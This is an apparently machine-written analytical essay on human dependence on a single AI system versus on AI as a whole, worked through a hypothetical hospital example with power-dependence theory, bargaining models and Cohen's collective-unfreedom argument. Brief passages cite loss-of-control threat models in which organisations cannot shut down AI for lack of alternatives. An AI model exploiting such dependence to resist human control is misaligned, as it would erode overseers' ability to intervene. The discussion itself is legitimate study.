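# Dependence on AI as a whole and dependence on any single AI system

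## Depending on one AI system and depending on AI

Users of artificial intelligence can depend on it in two ways. They may depend on one AI system, meaning one model in use, so that losing it would harm them even if every rival remained available. Or they may depend on AI as a category, so that losing any one system would do them little harm but losing all of them would do a great deal. Sociologists and economists have long studied dependence between people, firms and states, and researchers now apply similar ideas to firms that build AI into their work.

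Dependence on AI as a whole can be much greater than dependence on any single AI system. In a hypothetical example, 100 hospitals need their scans read, and four companies offer equally good AI services for this. Any one of the services could handle all 100 hospitals, while the available human readers could cover only 20. If one service shuts down, its customers move to the other three, and no hospital is left without a working scan service. If all four shut down together, 80 hospitals are. Checking the effect of losing each service separately would not reveal this larger loss.

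### Emerson's definition

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) defined one person or group's dependence on another by two variables. A depends more on B the more A has invested in goals that B mediates, and less the more easily A can reach those goals outside the relation with B. In one of his examples, a home builder's dependence on a loan agency grows with his desire for the house and shrinks as other agencies offer capital. The cost of the alternatives also matters, so a second lender who charges double reduces the builder's dependence less than one who charges the same.

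Emerson then defined power in terms of dependence. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and it equals A's dependence on B. B may therefore have this power for years without ever making a demand. Power in this sense also belongs to a relation, so saying that "B has power" is meaningless without saying over whom.

In the hospital example, the investment is constant because the hospitals want their scans read just as much whichever services are running. Only the availability elsewhere changes. A hospital using one service can turn to three others just as good, so its dependence on that service is nil. The only alternative left to AI as a whole is a group of human readers who can cover a fifth of the hospitals' work.

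Emerson specified only the direction of each effect and left the exact function to empirical work. He added that no single way of measuring the concept could be the proper one, so anyone who wants to quantify it has to choose a measure.

### Two withdrawals, two numbers

The simplest way to measure dependence is to compare what users have now with what they would have left if they lost one AI system or all of them. V is the value users get from a given set of AI systems when people do whatever they can of the remaining work, minus whatever they lose by switching.

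- **Single-system dependence** = V(all) − V(all but one)
- **Category dependence** = V(all) − V(none)

V(none), the human fallback, is what people could still achieve without any AI, within a stated time and at a stated cost. For the hospitals, single-system dependence is 100 − 100 = 0 and category dependence is 100 − 20 = 80.

Adding up the losses from withdrawing each service alone does not give the loss from withdrawing all four. Each single loss here is zero because the other three services are still available to take over the work, and in a general withdrawal they are not. If the services shut down one after another, the successive losses are 0, 0, 0 and 80, which do add up to the category figure, and the whole loss comes from whichever service shuts down last.

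Adding up the losses from removing each system alone can also overstate the loss from removing both. Suppose one AI system marks the suspicious areas on a scan, a second writes the report, and neither is any use without the other. The hospitals would lose 80 if either system were removed, and the same 80 if both were, but the two single losses add up to 160.

Even if hospitals cannot switch services, adding up the losses from each service failing alone understates the loss from all four failing together. Suppose contracts tie 25 hospitals to each of the four services. When one service fails, all the human readers work for its 25 hospitals and cover 20 of them, so the loss is 5. Four such losses add up to 20. When all four services fail, the same readers can cover only 20 of the 100 hospitals, so the loss is again 80. The sum is too low because it counts the same readers four times.

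The table compares the starting example with three other cases: a single system that nothing can replace, interchangeable systems with good human backup, and interchangeable systems with no human backup.

| Situation | V(all) | V(all but one) | V(none) | Single-system dependence | Category dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four services, readers for 20 hospitals | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
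| One indispensable service, readers for 20 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Four services, readers for 95 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Four services, no readers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Measuring dependence requires both numbers. Single-system dependence is 0 in the bottom two rows, but in one the hospitals could give up AI with little trouble, and in the other they would be left with nothing. Category dependence is 80 in the top two rows, but only the indispensable service could cause that loss by itself.

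Existing practice tends to place dependence on a single AI system and dependence on AI as a whole on one scale. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes that financial firms sort their AI dependencies into three classes. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider within acceptable effort and time, degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI path, and irreducible if there is no viable fallback. A customer-service chatbot backed by a staffed contact centre is degradable. A payment-monitoring model is irreducible if the firm has scrapped the old rules engine and has no other fallback.

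These classes are close to the cases in the table, and they work well for a firm worried about one supplier. But a dependency counts as substitutable as soon as one other provider could step in, regardless of what would happen if none could. In the bottom row of the table, a hospital checking its own supplier would find the dependency substitutable, but it is irreducible for all hundred hospitals if the four services stop together. Shelby acknowledges this difficulty and says it is an open problem how one firm's substitution check relates to failures correlated across a whole sector.

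### What exactly goes missing

Both measures also require deciding what counts as one AI system. A system may run as thousands of copies at once, and users will hardly notice when one copy crashes. A provider (the company or body that offers a system to users) may retire one model and keep newer ones from the same family, or drop a whole family and keep another. The provider itself may also go down altogether. People would call any of these "losing an AI system", but the loss is different in each case.

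Depending on a model is also different from depending on the company that hosts it. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that training produced), many companies can host it, so a user who loses one host can switch to another and keep the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares the traffic these open-weight models receive with the number of hosts that offer them. Heavily used models with many hosts form the stable core of the market, while heavy use with few hosts indicates concentration risk.

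Being able to get the same model from another host does not guarantee the same performance. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that hosts of an identical model differ substantially in accuracy, price and speed. Some cheap hosts were as accurate as the best one, while others were much less accurate. More expensive hosts were faster, but price was almost unrelated to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.05). A hospital that chose its backup host by price could end up with a less accurate system without knowing it.

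This is one reason to distinguish nominal substitutes, which can replace one another in ordinary conditions, from effective substitutes, where one still works for the user when another fails or refuses. Benchmarks run in ordinary conditions can show at most that systems are nominal substitutes.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% of the foundation-model market, and warns that a flaw at any one of them could spread quickly to every application built on its models. It adds that the damage might stay contained, because providers run several model families that fail in different ways and most application developers keep a backup with a different provider. If that is right, many applications already depend little on any single provider, though they may still depend heavily on having at least one.

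Brand names also do not show how many separate AI systems a user depends on, because products with different owners can inherit the same faults. This can happen when developers make both products by further training the same existing model, called a base model, or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives derivatives of GPT-4, Llama 3 or Gemini as examples, and notes that several AI agents built on one base model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, which defeats the purpose of having several. Suppose three of the four scan services come from one base model and a fault in it stops all three. The fourth takes over and the loss is still 0. If all four come from that base model, the loss is 80, because the hospitals' three spare suppliers fail too.

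### How long it stays missing

Losing one AI system does the most harm at the start, before users have switched to another. Losing all of them may hardly matter for the first hour if the scans can wait, but the harm grows with the queue. Over years, the hospitals could train more readers, provided that enough skilled people remain to teach them. The economist Kierzkowski made the same point about trade embargoes, arguing that an embargo is painful only if replacing the lost supplies is costly, and that the time it takes to build or re-establish an industry is one such cost.

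The best recent evidence on short outages comes from automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages and other incidents across 30 providers of AI and computing services and matched it with public records of this trading. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level (95% interval 49% to 92%). It was at 66% two days later and had recovered by the third day. Over the four days, there were about 15% fewer releases than normal. Programs already running kept trading as before.

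So losing access to one system still caused some loss, even in a market with many rivals. Perhaps switching assistants in the middle of a job is more trouble than waiting a day or two. Blockchain data cannot confirm this because they do not show which provider a developer uses or whether anyone switched. The loss also affected writing new code but not running finished code.

Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 removed one system from one country, and studies of software developers there found different effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the likelihood of a developer publishing a software release fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered quickly, with no systematic change in total activity. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity, but notes that the true effect may be larger because some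 Italians got round the ban with tools such as virtual private networks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic change in experienced developers' overall output, and found that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. Given these findings, quoting only the 50% fall would badly overstate the ban's effect.

Evidence on losing all AI is more limited because it has to come from volunteers or surveys. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go four working days without any large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They postponed or dropped some tasks and accepted lower standards in others. When one participant, a content creator, needed a second perspective, she preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok over asking another person.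 She depended little on any single system but heavily on AI as a whole. But the researchers had recruited people for their reliance on AI, and some participants who did turn to other people found them more helpful than the models.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which offered about 1,900 American users a randomly chosen sum, from $1 to $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. The average user would want $124.50, but the median was about $11, and 12% turned down even $500. The researchers capped valuations at $500, so the average is probably too low. They also caution that users could want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year.

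By July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same measure, put the total benefit to American consumers at $183 billion a year, up from $116 billion the year before. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth since then came from more people using AI.

These choices are hypothetical, and each respondent was thinking about giving up AI alone. The survey also had no matching question about giving up just one tool, so it can't directly compare the value of a single tool with the value of AI as a whole. The closest evidence is that people who used several tools did not value access significantly differently from people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a possible sign that the tools substitute for one another.

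### Dependence, leverage and power

Dependence is how much users would lose if one AI system, or every AI system, went away. Leverage is the ability to get concessions from users because they would suffer that loss. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance one actor could overcome in another, even if the first actor never makes a demand.

Dependence gives leverage only to someone who can cause the loss or call it off. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) trace the coercive power that states draw from trade to their control over borders, citizens and firms, which lets them interrupt trade or threaten to. No scan company has such control over AI. Each can withdraw only its own service, which would cause the hospitals a loss of 0, so threatening to do so would gain it nothing. A faulty update that stopped all four services would cause them a loss of 80, but an update is not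 an actor that can bargain. Emerson's equation describes relations between actors, so applying it to AI as a whole requires a separate argument that the systems, or the companies behind them, act as one.

Category dependence can constrain people even when nobody uses it against them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that retain the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system but struggle to intervene because they have no workable alternative. The hospitals could cancel all four contracts tomorrow, but 80 of them would then have nobody to read their scans.

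## Why competition weakens each AI provider but not all of them together

Suppose the 100 hospitals negotiate as a single buyer with the four scan services. A deal with any one service creates a gain of 80 over relying on the human readers. If the services compete, the hospitals keep all or most of that gain. If the services bargain as one, they can claim a large part of it. Similarly, a price rise across a whole market drives away fewer customers than a price rise by one firm.

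Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how people might divide what they can produce together. The analyst starts by writing down what each possible group could achieve without the others:

- The hospitals alone can achieve 20.
- The hospitals and at least one service can achieve 100.
- The services without the hospitals can achieve 0, because they have no scans to read.

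Assume that these figures are net of the cost of running the services, so a service that gets 0 breaks even.

### How rivals bid the gain away

The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by dealing only among its own members. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) describes it as the outcomes "from which there is no tendency to move away".

Suppose the hospitals hire service A and pay it 10 above its costs, which leaves them with 90. Service B earns nothing, so it offers to do the same work for 5 above its costs. The hospitals would then have 95 and B would have 5, and both prefer that to the deal with A. A can reply with an offer of 3, and so on. A rival can undercut any payment above costs, so the only division in the core gives the hospitals 100 and every service 0.

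This argument does not depend on the human readers. If they all retired, the hospitals could achieve 0 without AI instead of 20, but B would still undercut A and the price would still fall to 0. The hospitals' dependence on AI as a whole would rise from 80 to 100, with no change in what they pay or how many scans get read. A manager who watched only prices and service quality could not detect this change. Someone would have to check what the hospitals could still do without any AI.

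In the core, no service can get more than the amount by which the total would fall if it left. That amount is the hospitals' single-system dependence, which is 0. If the four services bargain as one, the limit becomes the hospitals' category dependence, so together they could get anything from 0 to 80, or from 0 to 100 once the readers have gone. The readers therefore limit what the services can charge only when the services stop competing.

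### The Shapley value, step by step

A price of exactly 0 is an extreme result, and real negotiations often leave the losing side with something. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives a less extreme division. Each party receives the amount it adds to the total when the parties join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

With the hospitals and four rival services there are five parties:

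1. The hospitals arrive first in one fifth of the orders. They add 20, the service that comes next adds 80, and the other three add nothing.
2. A service arrives first in the other four fifths. It adds nothing, because it has no scans, and the hospitals add the full 100 whenever they arrive.
3. The hospitals therefore get 1/5 × 20 + 4/5 × 100 = 84.
4. A given service gets something only if the hospitals arrive first and it arrives second. The chance of that is 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, so its value is 80 × 1/20 = 4.

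The four services get 16 in total, but not necessarily 4 each. The hospitals might pay all 16 to the one service they hire, with each of the four having a one in four chance of being hired.

Wiese (2012), in *The Shapley-Emerson framework and the power-definition paradox*, interprets such values this way, using a market for gloves as an example. One trader has a left glove, four traders have a right glove each, and only a pair is worth anything. The owner of the left glove gets 4/5 of the value of a pair, and each of the others gets 1/20. Once the hospitals have no human readers, they are in the same position as the owner of the left glove, so they get 80 and each service gets 5.

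So losing the readers changes the Shapley division only slightly. What the hospitals could achieve without AI falls by 20, but their share falls by only 4, from 84 to 80. The effect is smaller with more competitors, and if there were nine services, the hospitals' share would fall from 92 to 90.

The Shapley value also captures a loss that the count of scans misses. If one of the four services leaves, every scan still gets read, but the hospitals' share drops from 84 to 80 because there are fewer bidders. The service that left also loses 4, its entire share. Wiese notes that under the Shapley value, any two parties always lose the same amount if one of them withdraws. Comparing their losses therefore can't show which has the stronger bargaining position, but the terms of the deal can, since the hospitals keep 84 and the service keeps 4.

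The core and the Shapley value can't both describe where the bidding ends. Under the Shapley division, the hospitals and any one service receive a total of 88, but they could produce 100 without the other services, so they have a reason to break away. The Shapley value makes more sense as an estimate of what each party can expect before anyone knows how the negotiations will go.

The core has some experimental support. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016), a review of laboratory work, cites a 1993 finding by Bienenstock and Bonacich that the core predicted relative bargaining power about as well as the leading sociological theories. If the core is the better guide to a market with strong competition, the price there may give no sign that the human readers have gone.

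### Four services with one negotiator

Wiese points out that a firm whose customers already depend on it may still try to merge with its competitors, because merging removes the customers' alternatives and makes them more dependent on the firm. If the four scan services merged or appointed one negotiator, only two parties would remain. Half the time the hospitals arrive first and add 20, and the services then add 80. The other half, the services arrive first and add nothing, and the hospitals then add 100. The hospitals therefore average 60 and the services 40, while each side would get 50 if there were no human readers.

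| Human readers can cover | How the services bargain | Services' total in the core | Services' total, Shapley value | Hospitals, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hospitals | As rivals | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| 20 hospitals | As one | 0 to 80 | 40 | 60 |
| None | As rivals | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| None | As one | 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 |

In all four rows, every hospital gets its scans read and the services are equally good. The rows differ only in the number of readers and the number of negotiators.

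Losing the readers leaves the hospitals worse off by at most 4 while the services compete, but by 10 if the services bargain as one. The services also have more to gain from joining forces once the readers have gone. Joining raises their total by 24 with the readers there (from 16 to 40) and by 30 without them (from 20 to 50). Hospitals that let their readers go because AI is cheap and plentiful would therefore make it more profitable for the services to stop competing.

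### When joining forces pays

Bargaining together helps suppliers who can replace one another, but it can hurt suppliers whose products work only in combination. Horn and Wolinsky (1988) showed this for trade unions in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*. In their model, a firm must reach agreement with two groups of workers, who decide before bargaining whether to form one union or two. They form one if the firm can replace either group with the other, and two if it needs both.

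The Shapley value gives the same pattern for hospitals with two suppliers. Two interchangeable scan services get 13.3 each, or 26.7 in total, if they bargain separately, and 40 if they bargain as one. The two systems from the earlier example, one for marking scans and one for writing reports, are useless without each other. The gain of 80 requires the hospitals and both systems, so each of the three parties gets a third of it. The two suppliers get 53.3 in total if they stay separate but only 40 if they merge, because merging leaves one party on their side that can stop the work instead of two.

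Horn and Wolinsky modelled a sequence of offers and counter-offers, so these figures illustrate their result without reproducing their payoffs. By the same reasoning, two developers of rival AI models would gain more from bargaining together than a model developer and its only possible chip supplier would.

Merging benefits even interchangeable services only if enough of them join. If two of the four merge, three sellers remain and each gets 80 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 6.7. The merged pair therefore gets less than the 8 its members had between them, while each outsider goes from 4 to 6.7. If three merge, the trio gets 13.3, barely more than the 12 its members had, and the remaining service also gets 13.3. In the core, a partial merger achieves nothing, because two remaining sellers are enough to bid the price down to 0.

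Aumann's *Disadvantageous monopolies* (1973) gives examples of markets where traders who combined to control the whole supply of a good could end up worse off than under competition. These markets contain one large trader, representing the combined group, and many small ones.

Combining can backfire because it rules out deals in which some members of the group side with outsiders. With fewer ways to break away, more divisions of the gains become stable, and some of the new ones may be worse for the group than the old one. The four scan services don't run this risk in the core if they all combine, because they get 0 there as rivals. Suppliers who already make a profit as competitors could lose some of it by combining.

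Later work narrowed down when this can happen. *Advantageous monopolies* (1977) proves that, in markets with one large trader and a single type of small trader, each core outcome is at least as good for the monopolist as some competitive outcome. The proof assumes either that the small traders are all treated equally or that they share the same mathematically simple preferences. *Disadvantageous syndicates and stable cartels* (1987) uses the nucleolus, another rule for dividing joint gains, to offer an explanation of Aumann's paradox in markets for two goods that buyers need together. So a monopoly usually has reason to expect better terms than competitors would get, but this depends on the structure of the market.

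### Coalitions in the laboratory

Sociologists have tested what happens when weak bargainers combine. Neuhofer and colleagues describe the usual experiment. Researchers randomly assign each participant to a position in a small network, and linked participants negotiate how to split a fixed number of points. They exchange offers until they agree or run out of time. A pair that fails to agree gets nothing.

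In the networks most like the hospital example, one central participant can deal with any of several others but complete only one deal per round. The others have to outbid one another or risk being left out. According to a research-grant summary on Grantome, earlier experiments had made coalitions impossible by letting participants communicate only with those they were bargaining with. Their results therefore show what happens when the weak side has no way to organise.

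In 1984 Cook and Gillmore set up a network of three people in which some links were worth more than others, giving one person an advantage, and let the two weaker participants form a coalition. The two combined more often when the network was more unequal. When they did, the strong participant and the coalition split the points almost equally. An equal split of the hospitals' gain of 80 would give the services 40, which is also their Shapley value when they bargain as one.

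Borch and Willer (2006) analysed the choices that weak participants face in these networks. Suppose each of the four services asks for half the gain, or 40. The hospitals don't care which one they hire, so each service has a one in four chance of the job and can expect 10. But a service that asks for 39 gets the job for certain. The others then have to ask for less than 39, and the price falls until nobody makes a profit. The services are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the others even though all four would do better by holding at 40. The hospitals are not, because some service will always want to deal with them.

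Borch and Willer then ran ten sessions and found that weak participants who formed coalitions escaped the dilemma and offset the strong side's power. Coalitions among participants who were already strong did not have this effect.

A coalition's members may still be tempted to leave it. If the coalition is larger than it needs to be, one member can leave and make a separate deal while the rest stay. Neuhofer and colleagues report that Simpson and Macy allowed this in a 2001 experiment and expected the oversized coalitions to fall apart, but the coalitions held together. Members may have stayed because each expected others to leave in the next round and saw that its own cooperation would then matter.

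Coalitions helped weak participants in only some networks. In *The Structural Embeddedness of Collective Goods*, Simpson and Willer (2005) developed a theory of which networks let weak participants gain from acting together, and their experiments strongly supported it. Where the central participant could complete only one deal per round, coalitions raised the weak participants' earnings substantially, and the central participant ended up with less than half the points. Where the central participant could deal with everyone, coalitions changed nothing because the weak participants already had no need to outbid each other.

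Simpson and Willer had added penalties that removed the temptation to free-ride, so their results show what a coalition can win if its members stay in it. In *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, Pamela Oliver describes an experiment with a different structure, in which weak players could either compete to ally with one strong player or all unite without that player. Selective incentives, which reward or penalise individuals for their part in a group effort, affected the chance of collective action as she had predicted. Walker and Willer (2014) found that coalitions became more likely when weak participants were told that others in their position favoured one, even though the experimenters had made up those preferences.

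These experiments make it plausible that a group of interchangeable suppliers could win much better terms by acting together. They don't show how likely the suppliers are to do so, because the participants were people playing for points in small groups, and the researchers gave them a ready-made way to combine. The four scan services would have to set up a coalition themselves and keep it together, and competition law might forbid it.

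### Capacity, switching and the single buyer

The price of 0 depends on each service having enough spare capacity to take over from another. Suppose instead that each can handle only 25 hospitals. If one leaves, the other three cover 75 and the human readers another 20, so the hospitals lose 5, and each service can charge up to 5 in the core. Without the readers, the hospitals lose 25 if one service leaves, and each can charge up to 25. The services could then raise their prices as soon as the readers left, and the hospitals' loss would show up in their bills.

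When capacity is this tight and there are no readers, the services also have no reason to combine. Their Shapley total is 50 whether they bargain separately or together, because the hospitals need all four. The network in which the central participant could deal with everyone gave a similar result. Once each service has room for 34 hospitals, competition brings the price in the core back to 0, because any three services can then serve all the hospitals.

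Switching also has to be cheap. Suppose the hospitals already use service A and moving to another would cost them 10. A can charge up to 10 before the hospitals would save money by leaving. The readers still don't affect this limit, because switching to a rival would leave the hospitals with 90, while using the readers would leave them with only 20.

But if switching costs 90, the readers become the better alternative and limit A's price to 80. Without them, A could charge up to 90. So a supplier whose customers are thoroughly locked in has reason to care whether those customers could manage without AI.

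The calculations also treat the hospitals as one buyer. If the hospitals have no human readers, this assumption doesn't change the result of either method. Each hospital's scans are worth 1 to it, the four services bid separately for its business, and a hundred such negotiations add up to the same division as one large negotiation. Separate hospitals might bargain less skilfully or know less about what others pay, and neither method accounts for that.

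The human readers can cover any 20 of the 100 hospitals, so a single hospital that stops using AI can expect to find a reader. One buyer acting for all 100 would know that there are only enough readers for 20, but separate hospitals could each be counting on the same few readers.

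## When one user can give up AI but all users cannot

The hospitals depend on AI in much the same way as workers depend on employers in Karl Marx's account. As the philosopher G. A. Cohen reports Marx's view, a worker can leave one capitalist for another, but he must sell his labour to some capitalist to make a living.

Cohen thought that an individual worker could often escape even this, by saving and borrowing enough to buy a small business. But the workers could not all escape, because there are far fewer such openings than workers. The hospitals have the same problem. Any one of them could give up AI and hire human readers, but there are only enough readers for 20 of the 100.

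### The locked room

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with a single key. Any of them can use it to open the door, but the door will let only one person out and then shut for good. Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, notes that Cohen also assumes nobody leaves. Each of the ten is therefore free to go, but only as long as the other nine stay.

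Cohen called a group collectively unfree to do something if its members cannot all do it. He measured this by the share of members who could do it, so a smaller share means greater unfreedom. The share is 1 in 10 for the people in the room and 20 in 100 for the hospitals. The other 80 hospitals account for the entire category dependence of 80.

If all the human readers retired, the ratio would fall to 0. No single hospital could then give up AI either, and every manager would know it. The dependence is easier to miss at a ratio of 0.2, because separate hospitals may each be counting on the same few readers.

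### The argument in steps

Applied to the hospitals, Cohen's argument runs as follows:

1. Any one hospital could give up AI, because it could hire human readers.
2. The readers can cover only 20 of the 100 hospitals.
3. So each hospital can give up AI only if at least 80 others do not.
4. A group is collectively unfree to do something if its members cannot all do it.
5. So the hospitals are collectively unfree to give up AI, although each is free to do so.
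6. Hospitals without readers or AI would leave scans unread, so this unfreedom is a serious one.

Critics of Cohen have challenged the equivalents of steps 1, 4 and 6.

### Whether each hospital is free to leave

Cohen argued that each worker is free to leave the working class because there are more ways out than workers trying to use them. George Brenkert questioned step 1 as it applies to workers, and Cohen restated and defended his argument in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985).

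For the hospitals, the argument works as long as few of them want to stop using AI. There is room for 20 to go back to human readers this year, so three could do it easily, but if 30 tried at once, ten would fail. A serious fault in the AI services would make many hospitals try at once, so they could be able to switch back for years and then be unable to in the week they needed to. Hospitals that foresaw this would hire readers early, and each one that did would give the rest more reason to hurry, as in a bank run.

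In *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, Ehring (1989) argues that individual freedom to leave is a matter of degree, and that workers have less of it than Cohen supposed. He imagines a prison where any inmate can earn six months outside, but hardly any can stay out permanently. An inmate who stays in prison has a guaranteed payoff of 10. One who goes out has a 5% chance of permanent release, worth 50, and a 95% chance of going back to prison, worth 5. The expected payoff of going out is 7.25, which is not a terrible alternative, and a returned inmate can try again after a year of hard work and saving.

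A hospital could be in a similar position if it hired human readers and then lost them to a richer neighbour six months later. Step 1 is therefore incomplete unless it includes how long the hospital has to manage without AI and how much it can afford to pay.

### Whether anyone has to do the forcing

Another objection is that nobody is forcing the group to do anything. Ehring summarises four replies that Cohen gave on behalf of the workers:

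- People can be forced by circumstances as well as by other people.
- If a human agent is needed, the workers who leave and close the exit behind them can fill that role.
- So can the capitalists, who enforce their property rights.
- Even if the workers are not unfree, they suffer from a regrettable inability.

The reply about property rights is hard to apply to the hospitals, because an AI company that refuses to run its model for free does not prevent anyone from training people to read scans. The reply about closing the exit does apply, since each hospital that hires readers leaves fewer for the rest. But the argument about hospitals depends only on the last and weakest reply, because 80 of them would lose their scan readings whether or not it is right to call them "unfree".

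The same answer works against Frank Hindriks's view that a group can be free or unfree only if it can make decisions as a group. On this view, 100 hospitals might qualify if they had a joint purchasing body but would not if they were separate, even though they would lose 80 in both cases.

### Counting only individual freedom

Many philosophers think a society's freedom is just the sum of its members' freedom. Schmidt defends this view, which he calls individualism. He argues that freedom is valuable because it is valuable for individuals. He also argues that anyone who counts the freedom of groups as well has to say which groups, since a person belongs to a class, perhaps a church, and also the set of people who share her surname.

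Cohen's room is a problem for individualism. Schmidt compares it with a second prison, in which people can leave one after another without locking anyone else in. Every inmate in both prisons has the option of leaving, so simply counting options gives the two prisons the same score, even though people are plainly less free in Cohen's.

An example in Gray's *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (1988) makes it hard to accept one possible solution, that people are free to do something only if they can all do it at once. A telephone network cannot carry calls from all its subscribers at the same moment, but nobody concludes that telephones make them unfree.

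Schmidt also discusses a reply by Matthew Kramer, who holds that an option is worth less if using it harms other people. Each inmate of Cohen's room can leave only by trapping the nine others, so on his view each has less freedom than an inmate who can leave harmlessly. Schmidt answers with a room in which the other nine are convicted criminals and you are innocent. You would do no wrong by shutting them in, but you must first wait two hours, and Kramer's account leaves out the fact that until then your freedom depends on whether one of them walks out.

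Schmidt's own solution uses the republican theory of freedom, in which a person is less free when someone else has unchecked power over her, even if that power is never used. In Cohen's room, any inmate can imprison the other nine for good. An inmate can prevent this only by leaving first and imprisoning everyone else, which is poor protection. Each inmate is therefore individually less free, and Schmidt can explain the difference between the prisons without counting the freedom of groups.

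This solution fits the hospitals badly. Each hospital that gives up AI uses one of 20 places, so the others lose the option only after 20 hospitals have taken it. Schmidt says that telephone subscribers have very little power over one another because they could block a call only by acting together. He also concedes that his analysis of the room does not apply to workers, since employers dominate them more than other workers do. For workers, he looks at the people who control access to better positions, such as university admissions officers and employers who can choose as they like.

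A staffing agency could become such a gatekeeper for the hospitals if it employed all the remaining readers. If all the hospitals stopped using AI, the agency would decide which 20 to serve. A rule fixed in advance, such as reading the most urgent scans first, would limit its power. Whether AI systems themselves could dominate the hospitals is a separate question, which depends on whether domination requires an agent.

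Individualism is in any case compatible with the figure of 80. If all AI services stop and every hospital is equally likely to get readers, each has a one in five chance of getting them and an expected loss of 0.8. The total over 100 hospitals is 80, calculated without referring to the freedom of a group. It would be a mistake to calculate each hospital's loss as if the other 99 still had AI.

The relevant group for Schmidt's question about which groups to count is everyone who would lose AI at the same time and turn to the same readers. If a failure affects only 15 hospitals, the readers can cover them all and the ratio is 1. If it affects 40, the ratio is 0.5, and it falls to 0.2 only if the failure affects all 100.

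### Harmless cases

The political theorist Jon Elster observed that structures like Cohen's occur throughout social life, and Cohen agreed. Most of them do no harm. Cohen considered a coach trip with fewer seats than tourists. Suppose a hotel has 100 guests, the coach has 40 seats and only 30 guests want to go. The guests are collectively unfree to take the trip, with a ratio of 0.4, but nobody has reason to complain. Similarly, the people in a city could not all become bus conductors, but this is no hardship if there are other jobs.

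If all 100 guests wanted to go, it would be natural to say that they were not all free to. So it seems better to accept that the unfreedom in these cases is real and ask how much it matters than to deny that there is any. For Cohen, the workers' case mattered because those who cannot leave have to work under someone else's control.

The ratio alone cannot settle this. A telephone network that can carry calls from 10 of its 100 subscribers at once has a ratio of 0.1, the same as the locked room. But callers who find the lines busy can try again in a few minutes, while the people left in the room are there for life.

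Which position the hospitals are in depends on how long AI is gone. After a one-day stoppage, the services have enough spare capacity to clear the backlog, but if AI stays unavailable, the backlog never clears. Step 6 is therefore true of a long withdrawal, and of scans too urgent to wait a day.

### When no one can give up AI alone

Users can also face the reverse problem, in which none can give up AI alone but all could do so together. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could cause this. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind firms that accept it. Once firms have to compete with AI-managed operations, they need more AI to keep up, so systems that began by writing emails end up running departments and supply chains. Managers hand over authority without wanting to, because keeping it would put them at an immediate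 disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same of armed forces, since a military without AI would be outmatched.

A version of the hospital example with enough human readers for all 100 hospitals shows how the trap works. AI is faster than the human readers but medically no better, and it costs each hospital 0.1 more. The hospitals compete for a fixed number of patients, who prefer quick results. A hospital without AI loses patients worth 0.3 to rivals that have it.

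- If every hospital uses AI, each ends up with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
- If one hospital stops alone, it saves the 0.1 but loses patients, and ends up with 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
- If all of them stop, each ends up with 1.

No hospital will stop using AI by itself, because it would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. But if all 100 stopped together, each would gain 0.1. Category dependence, calculated as before, is 90 − 100 = −10. It is negative because the hospitals would be better off if AI disappeared.

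Hospitals would all gain by giving up AI together only if AI costs more than it is worth once they all have it. If AI were instead 0.1 cheaper than human readers, each hospital would have 1.1 when all of them used it, and each would lose 0.1 if they all stopped. A hospital that stopped alone would still fall to 0.7, a loss of 0.4. Rivalry would then make each hospital seem to need AI more than it did, but AI would also be doing some good.

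*Superintelligence Strategy* describes something closer to this mixed case. It says that people justify each small step by the time or money it saves, and some of those savings would presumably be real. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that people will lose control of their own economy, a harm that would not appear in any one firm's accounts. They are predicting where competition will lead, and they do not show how many firms are already caught in it.

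Surveys that ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI alone cannot detect the trap, because a person could refuse the money and still prefer that nobody had AI. The Americans who turned down $500 for a month without AI may find it that useful, or some may fear falling behind colleagues who use it. To find out, researchers would also have to ask about a month in which everyone else gave it up too.

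A competitive trap can become a dependence that users cannot end even by acting together. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills they would need to take over again, until switching AI off becomes as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. Hospitals in the trap could all return to human readers today. But if those readers leave the profession while the hospitals wait for one another to move, the hospitals will have too few readers to replace AI, even if they agree to stop using it.

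### Different remedies

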